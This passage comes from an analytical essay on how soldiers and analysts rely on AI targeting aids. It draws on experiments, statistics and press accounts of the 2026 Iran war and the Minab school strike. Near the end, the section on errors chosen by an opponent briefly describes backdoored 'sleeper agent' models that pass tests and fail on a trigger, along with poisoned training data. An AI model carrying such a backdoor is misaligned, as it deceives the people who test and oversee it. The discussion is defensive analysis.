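The officers also faced a different choice from participants in the experiments, who judged intelligence from one source or the other. An officer with a long list of AI-generated targets may have had no equivalent list from human analysts, in which case rejecting the AI's targets would have left far fewer to strike. In the formula, pressure to strike raises *V* and a permissive policy on civilian casualties lowers *H*, and both changes reduce how sure an officer needs to be.

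Suppose commanders treat the expected harm as half as important as the military gain, and believe from a sample check that the system is right 90% of the time. An officer who accepts these figures needs to be only 50% sure of a target to approve it, and so will approve almost every target on the list without further study. These quick approvals would then result mainly from the commanders' earlier decisions about accuracy and acceptable harm. Researchers who ask individuals in an experiment whether they trust AI would not detect this kind of reliance, because the organisation has made the choice for them.

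*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes another way trust can become almost irrelevant, which is when an AI system filters the options that reach the commander. In Talbert's example, a screen fills with structures and heat signatures, and aircraft have only minutes of fuel left when the AI highlights one building. The commander may doubt the AI but have no time to find an alternative. The Missouri group's missile-site search had a similar limitation, since people could reject the detector's candidates but could not find the site it had left off the list.

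If vengefulness towards an adversary makes people more willing to approve strikes in an experiment, it could have a larger effect during a war in which they have lost friends or relatives. Participants may also have been more careful because they knew researchers were studying them, as one reader of Schneier's blog suggested.

Faster targeting would raise concerns even if approval were careful. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day, over 180 times the rate. Armed forces have often left lawful targets alone partly because they could not find or attack them all. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University argue that faster target production weakens this restraint, even if every target is genuine. One of their proposals is to presume an AI-assisted strike illegal if the civilian harm exceeds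 a fixed limit. Their argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky acknowledges it is unclear whether armies in a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without AI.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

*Black Box Warfare* measured how the source of intelligence affected approvals, not whether people noticed a wrong visual label. The West Point aircraft survey had tested this, and so did research for the Australian Army. A 2023 pilot study suggested that labels from vision AI, software that detects and names objects on a screen, influenced people's moral decisions. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues followed it with their better-controlled film experiment in August and September 2024, in which labels had no significant effect on cadets' decisions to shoot.

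Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, present the work as a realistic simulation. Their article covers the same 81 officer cadets and has the same results table, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

Each cadet played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team from 500 metres away with a remotely controlled weapon. Civilians in the area also carried weapons, so a cadet could open fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Cadets watched films of about 20 seconds each and clicked the mouse to shoot. In half of the films, a person in military or civilian clothes produced a rifle or a camera. In the rest, a man or a woman produced a gun or a phone. The researchers added labels that imitated a commercial product called Athena AI. A third of the films had a correct label,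 a third had a wrong label and a third had no label.

The table shows the percentage of right decisions in the original films and in the darkened, blurred versions.

| | Clear films | Dark, blurred films |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| No label | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong label | 75.9% | 72.2% |

The paper presents these figures as results for the rifle-and-camera films alone, but they must cover all the films, because they average to the overall accuracy rates of 77.6% and 69.4%. Cadets were right in only 61% of the clear rifle-and-camera films and 49% of the blurred ones.

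The experiment could have missed a ten-point improvement in decisions to shoot, which many commanders would consider very large. If one treats each decision as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the benefit of a correct label over a wrong one runs from about −5 to +11 percentage points in the clear films and from about −15 to +10 in the blurred films.

The object in the person's hand had a much stronger effect. For a person in uniform with a wrong label, the researchers' model predicts that cadets would decide correctly 94% of the time if the person held a rifle, but only 32% of the time if the person held a camera. In the blurred films, the figures were 87% and 20%. The cadets usually shot the person with the camera, which the researchers attributed to the camera's unusual shape.

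The camera was already hard to recognise in the clear films, so a correct label had plenty of room to help. This makes it less convincing that the labels failed in the first round because the objects were too easy to see. Some cadets may have recognised the unfamiliar device as a camera and still thought its owner was hostile. A label naming the object would not have shown them what the person intended to do with it.

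Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also conclude that the cadets hesitated to shoot. They report that cadets were right 96% of the time when they should have held fire and 69% of the time when they should have fired. This cannot be correct if cadets shot most of the people with cameras. The percentages make more sense if they mean that 96% of decisions to hold fire and 69% of decisions to shoot were right. On this reading, the cadets were too ready to shoot, and a useful aid would mainly need to stop them from shooting unarmed people.

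The cadets thought the labels had some influence. They said the labels had harmed the decision in 34% of answers after the clear films with wrong labels, and in 45% after the blurred ones. Yet they were no less accurate with wrong labels in the blurred films. They were also very confident in their decisions, even the wrong ones. Many said they stopped trusting the AI once they had seen it make a mistake, as Dzindolet's students had done when searching for camouflaged soldiers.

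Such distrust was justified in this experiment, because the labels were wrong as often as they were right and so gave the cadets no useful information. The briefing had also warned that labels could be incorrect. The experiment is therefore better evidence that cadets can disregard a useless aid than that they would reject a good one, although Dobos and colleagues suggest that their findings point to underreliance on AI, or even active disregard of it, as a real problem.

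The researchers leave open the possibility that labels would have an effect in battle. They note that the cadets had plenty of time, the films were repetitive and the threat was usually obvious. They recommend testing labels that are right about 80% of the time, in scenes with more people, poorer visibility and less time to decide. Cadets would then lose useful help if they ignored every label, but would be wrong in about one labelled scene in five if they followed them all.

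## How far the results carry over to other people, tasks and operations

The Australian cadets disregarded labels that were wrong half the time, while officers in the press reports on Gaza described approving an AI system's targets in seconds. Experiments with cadets may help predict what such officers will do, but that depends largely on fidelity, meaning how closely a testbed resembles the real work in its images, people, pressures and consequences.

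One argument for simple tasks is that anyone who uses an aid has to combine their own uncertain impression with uncertain advice, and they use the same attention and memory whether the screen shows a launcher or a square of coloured dots. Researchers can also control the advice in simple tasks, which nobody can do in real strikes, so they can tell whether it changed people's answers.

The results may not carry over to analysts' work, because the features the experiments leave out may be the ones that make people rely on aids at work. A typical participant sees many targets, works alone for a short time, loses little from a mistake and has no enemy trying to mislead them. An analyst may go days without seeing a target and work under a superior who wants results.

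A feature missing from the experiment undermines a conclusion only if it changes the effect the experiment measured. Suppose people in a laboratory follow 40% of wrong advice with one display and 30% with a second. Time pressure at work might raise both figures by 30 points, and the second display would still be better. Or it might leave people no time to read the extra information on the second display, and the difference would vanish. Comparisons made in a laboratory will therefore sometimes hold at work, even though the percentages are unlikely to.

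### Rare targets

In many of the experiments, about half of the images contained a target, but the Missouri group's search area had only about one missile site per 5,500 square kilometres. When targets are rare, most alarms can be false, as with Du's airport scanner. Suppose an aid marks 90% of targets and raises a false alarm on 10% of empty images. If 500 of 1,000 images contained a target, it would give 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones. If only 10 did, it would give 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

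| | Half contain a target | 2% contain a target |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a target | 500 | 20 |
| Targets marked | 450 | 18 |
| False alarms | 50 | 98 |
| Alarms that are right | 450 of 500 (90%) | 18 of 116 (16%) |
| Silences that are right | 450 of 500 (90%) | 882 of 884 (99.8%) |

Someone who acts on every alarm will usually be right in the first case and usually wrong in the second. Even if the user inspects each marked image and judges 84% of them correctly, they will accept about 15 of the 18 real targets and 16 of the 98 false alarms, so about half of their reports will still be wrong.

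Experiments also need more images when targets are rare. To see how people respond to 20 of this aid's misses, a researcher needs about 400 images if half contain a target, but about 10,000 if 2% do.

Some recent evidence comes from face matching, in which a person decides whether two photographs show the same man. At a border, the rare event is a traveller who does not match the photograph. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) gave 78 people three blocks of 40 pairs, with advice from a real face-recognition program. The faces belonged to different people in 50% of pairs in one block, 10% in another and 5% in the third. Participants did not know these rates and received no feedback. Their overall accuracy did not change significantly, but they were more inclined to answer "match" when mismatches were rare.

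Accuracy can stay stable even when people miss many more mismatches, since someone who missed every mismatch in the 10% block would still have scored 90%. The researchers' statistical model implies that a typical person would catch a typical mismatch 87% of the time in the balanced block, 64% in the 10% block and 87% in the 5% block. Rarity is unlikely to have reduced detection at 10% but not at 5%. The 10% and 5% blocks contained only four and two mismatches respectively, so the difference probably depends on which faces happened to be in them. Only one mismatch in each of these two blocks came with a wrong "match" from the program, so the experiment provides very little evidence about the case a border guard most needs to catch.

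According to Kokje and colleagues, earlier studies without an aid had mixed results. Papesh and Goldinger found that people were significantly worse at detecting mismatches when mismatches were rare, but two other studies found no such effect. Papesh and Goldinger gave their participants feedback, which may have taught them that "match" was nearly always the right answer. In several studies, people's response bias shifted towards the common answer.

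This shift is not necessarily a mistake. If 2% of images contain a target, an observer with a d′ of 2 makes the fewest errors with a response bias (c) of about 1.9, but reports only 17% of the targets. An armed force that wants to find more targets has to decide how many false reports it will accept for each real target.

Compliance rates from experiments with many targets are among the results least likely to hold in operations. Rice's finding that false alarms and misses affect different behaviours is more likely to hold, because it concerns how people respond to each kind of error rather than how many errors they see.

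### Whether a military picture changes reliance

People fail to get the full benefit of an aid in abstract, civilian and military tasks. In the abstract task used in *Leaving money on the table*, people used the most reliable aids least efficiently, which the researchers attribute to people not increasing their reliance enough as an aid improves. If analysts behave the same way, an agency that buys a better detector will get only part of the improvement it paid for.

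Face matching fits this pattern. In another experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 94 people, most of them young adults in Germany, compared faces with the help of a program that was right about 93% of the time. They did better than without it, but on average no better than the program alone. When its advice was wrong, they did worse than with no advice. The program was the same throughout, but the screen described it as 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. Performance did not differ significantly between these descriptions. In the nine-country aircraft survey, a claim of extensive testing also made little difference to people's behaviour.

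In a third experiment, participants saw the program's rating of how similar the two faces were. The rating made them slightly more accurate and more certain, but did not help them reject wrong advice. Confidence ratings also brought little or no benefit in several of the military tasks.

Defence researchers sometimes use faces too. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues asked 295 people whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated. Three of the study's authors were from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Each face came with guidance, supposedly from either an AI or other people, that was right half the time. Participants agreed with the AI guidance on an average of 48.4 faces and with the human guidance on 46.9, which is not a significant difference. The West Point study had also found that the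 source of the advice, AI or human, mattered little.

Judging by the averages, participants agreed with about 76% of the right guidance and 43% of the wrong guidance. Pearson and colleagues take this gap as a sign that people used the guidance strategically, but someone who ignored it would have shown a larger gap. In an earlier study, people judged these faces correctly about 71% of the time without guidance. Someone that accurate who ignored the guidance would agree with it 71% of the time when it was right and 29% of the time when it was wrong. Seeing the guidance therefore seems to have made people more likely to agree with it in both cases, especially when it was wrong.

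Among those who received AI guidance, people with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Such attitudes are not necessarily harmful, since an inclination to follow guidance should help when the guidance is accurate. Carragher and colleagues, as summarised by Kokje and colleagues, found that people who trusted automation more gained more from a face-matching aid.

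These comparisons do not isolate the effect of a military picture, because the tasks also differ in difficulty, in the accuracy of the aid and in who took part. A direct test would change only what participants are told the picture represents. For example, researchers could use Wiczorek and Meyer's vertical bars and tell half the participants that the bars represent factory products and the other half that they represent missile parts.

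The story would probably have little effect on how efficiently people combine advice with their own impression, since they do this poorly whether they are judging dots, faces or ships. It could have more effect on which errors they are willing to risk, since Holbrook's participants were less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "ally".

### Incentives, feedback and length of use

Pay and penalties at work differ from those in an experiment. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, explain why this could change reliance even if people are perfectly rational. Working out an answer takes effort, so a person who cares only about their own costs and rewards will accept the aid's answer whenever

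P(aid right) ≥ P(own answer right) − effort / (reward + penalty)

where the reward is for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose the reward and penalty are each worth 1 and the effort costs 0.2. Someone who would be right 90% of the time alone should then accept advice that has only an 80% chance of being right. If the reward and penalty were ten times as large, they should accept it only if the chance was at least 89%.

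By this reasoning, higher stakes should make overreliance less common in war than in a laboratory, but a heavier workload should make it more common. The relevant stakes are the operator's own. An officer has little personal incentive to check targets if superiors count how many are approved but never find out which were wrong, however terrible a mistake would be for the people at the target.

Holstein and colleagues tested different incentives on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, they could accept an AI's answer or choose their own from a grid of 16 categories. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had solved the image themselves. The last group earned 3 pence, plus 6 more for solving images on which the AI's confidence was low.

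| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when AI confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer accepted without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| The same, on images where the AI was better than people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Right answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

The bonuses greatly reduced reliance, including on images where accepting the AI's answer would have been wise. The paper reports the differences in accuracy as highly significant, but a gap of one percentage point between groups of 60 people could easily be due to chance. Some participants also admitted that when they already agreed with the AI, they chose to solve the image just to collect the bonus.

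A few pence were enough to cut one measure of reliance by three-quarters. This is a strong reason not to treat any single laboratory rate of reliance as a fixed human tendency. It also suggests that an organisation could easily reward people for disagreeing with an aid without getting better decisions.

Feedback can help people learn how good an aid is, but what they learn depends on which errors they happen to see. In an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann that Kokje and colleagues describe, participants received feedback during a round in which all the advice was right. They then relied on the aid more, and made more errors when its advice was wrong. An aid that is right 93% of the time has almost a one-in-four chance of giving 20 right answers in a row, so even accurate feedback can mislead people for a while.

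Feedback in the field may also be one-sided. An analyst may hear that a vehicle marked by the aid was a farm truck, but not hear about a launcher that both the analyst and the aid missed. Such an analyst would learn to trust the aid less when it marks something, but not when it marks nothing.

Most of the experiments were too short to show the effects of habitual use. Even Smith's sonar operators used an aid for no more than about a day, and Patton's participants had only two unaided trials in which to show any loss of skill. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that repeated deference to AI may erode operators' ability to make complex assessments themselves. This is plausible, but they do not test it.

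### Procedure and expertise

Workplace procedure can determine when a person sees advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of presenting a program's advice. Participants saw it together with the faces, only if they asked for it, or only if it contradicted an answer they had already given. Neither of the last two significantly changed overall accuracy compared with the first. People followed advice more when they had asked for it, and less when it contradicted their earlier answer. Delaying advice reduced overreliance but increased underreliance.

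The program was right 92.5% of the time, so it gave right advice about 12 times as often as wrong advice. With an aid this accurate, rejecting right advice slightly more often can cancel out the benefit of a large fall in overreliance. An armed force might still prefer an answer-first rule for decisions in which following wrong advice could kill civilians and rejecting right advice would only cause a delay.

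Procedure also determines how many people check a recommendation. If two reviewers each miss 30% of an aid's errors, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9% of the errors. But if both consult the same out-of-date record, the second reviewer may catch no further errors. Participants in the experiments on visual tasks usually worked alone, so the results cannot show how independent the mistakes of real team members are.

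Expertise should reduce overreliance, because people who are better at a task need advice less. Skill may explain why the West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did. But experienced people still make errors with aids, as Smith's trained sonar operators did. Pearson and colleagues cite research on automated fingerprint systems, which give operators a ranked list of possible matches. The operators accept too many false matches at the top of the list and miss too many true ones further down. Analysts who receive a ranked list of targets might do the same.

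An organisation can also combine an expert's judgement with an aid's without asking the expert to weigh the aid's advice. According to Kokje and colleagues, Phillips and colleagues found in 2018 that fusing the judgements of one facial examiner and an algorithm gave perfect accuracy on their test. The examiner did not have to decide when to trust the algorithm, and so could neither over-rely nor under-rely on it. Fusion works for a question with two possible answers, such as whether two faces match, but it cannot settle whether a strike is worth the harm.

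### Errors chosen by an opponent

Experimenters often plant wrong advice at random, which makes it a fair sample of the aid's errors. An enemy will try to cause errors where they do the most damage. Suppose an aid classifies 100 sites, five of which contain launchers, and is wrong about five sites. If the errors fall at random, the aid will probably find all five launchers. If the enemy has learned how to hide launchers from it, all five errors may be missed launchers. The aid is 95% accurate in both cases, so an analyst who knew only that figure would have no warning of the missed launchers.

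Deception also weakens the assumption that the person and the aid make independent errors. A good decoy may mislead both, and copies of the same detector will tend to fail in the same way. But a pattern designed to cause software errors may look strange to a person, so analysts have good reason to examine the image itself as well as the detector's label.

An enemy can also choose when the errors occur. In their memo, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe "sleeper agents", models tampered with so that they behave normally in tests and fail when a trigger appears. They also warn of corrupted training data and false sensor readings. They say that researchers have observed such failures in experiments, and argue that these failures could plausibly affect military systems. In *The emerging AI battlespace*, Jingjie He (2026) cites studies of camouflage patches that target aerial detectors and of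 hidden triggers in networks trained on satellite images.

If Fysh and Bindemann's result holds for analysts, a long run of good advice would leave them especially vulnerable to a failure of this kind. An enemy could also use cheap decoys to set off false alarms until analysts stopped responding to real ones. Researchers could study both tactics by having one group of participants place targets and decoys for another group that uses the aid, and paying each group by its results.

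### What real cases can show

Real cases have the consequences that experiments lack, but they usually offer no comparison with how the same person would have acted without the aid. To show that an aid caused a mistake, an investigator needs to know both that and what the aid recommended. Accidents are also an unrepresentative sample. They may include a day when a crew followed wrong advice, but not the many days when crews followed right advice or rejected wrong advice without incident.

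In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that there was no AI to speak of at the time, and that investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel within range of enemy aircraft. On this account, the case is weak evidence about reliance on an aid, and better evidence that danger and workload can lead trained people to misidentify a target. It also shows that a wrong strike does not in itself imply that anyone trusted a machine too much.

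The Patriot shootings of 2003 are a closer match to overreliance because, by Horowitz and Kahn's account, the system made errors and the normal procedure for the people using it was to accept its output. The case supports the view that procedure can matter as much as an individual's trust. But it cannot show how often crews correctly overrode the system, or whether more sceptical crews would have let more enemy missiles through.

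The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 involved AI on a much larger scale. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. According to O'Connor, the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 in its first month.

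The first day's figure averages about one target every 86 seconds. This doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people were working at once and may have prepared some of the strikes long before. Estimating reliance would also require knowing how many of Maven's recommendations people rejected and how many were wrong.

The value of a recommendation may also have fallen during the war. According to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, the head of US Central Command had told Washington by July that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. If few genuine targets remain, a larger share of the places that a detector marks will be false alarms, even if the detector is as good as before. Officers who learned to trust it in the first week could then rely on it too much.

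### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026), though other counts differ. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the US government had not directly accepted blame, and O'Connor reported in late November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

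The press accounts of what went wrong rely largely on anonymous sources. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data programs were to blame. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed the human analysts behind the target lists and thought the site had probably come from a list the United States had compiled over decades. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but that the note went unseen and the relevant systems were not connected.

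In October, Bloomberg's sources attributed a larger role in the strike to Maven. According to EconoTimes' summary of their account, military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven then included it among its recommended targets. The sources said some Central Command personnel had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike.

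According to all these accounts, the military's information was out of date, but they do not establish whether AI changed the outcome. If Bloomberg's sources are right, people followed a wrong recommendation, which is overreliance in the behavioural sense. But the military's own records already contained the same mistake, and some researchers do not count such shared mistakes as overreliance in experiments. Officers might have attacked the site even without Maven, or a slower process might have given someone time to discover the school.

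The reports show why a reviewer needed evidence separate from the military's target records, such as a comparison of old and new satellite images. Checking Maven's recommendation against those records would only have repeated the error. Public information would also have helped, since Albergotti cites a Reuters report that even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

Studying many strikes could be more informative than studying a single disaster. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early US use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Harm increased when the military introduced AI, but the timing alone does not establish that AI was the cause, because the rules for strikes or the intensity of the fighting may also have changed.

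Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks afterwards whether a decision was right. Armed forces could reduce this risk by recording each recommendation, the reviewer's decision and what they later learned about the target. If reviewers also judged a random sample of sites before seeing the aid's advice, the records would show how often the advice changed their minds and whether it changed them for the better.
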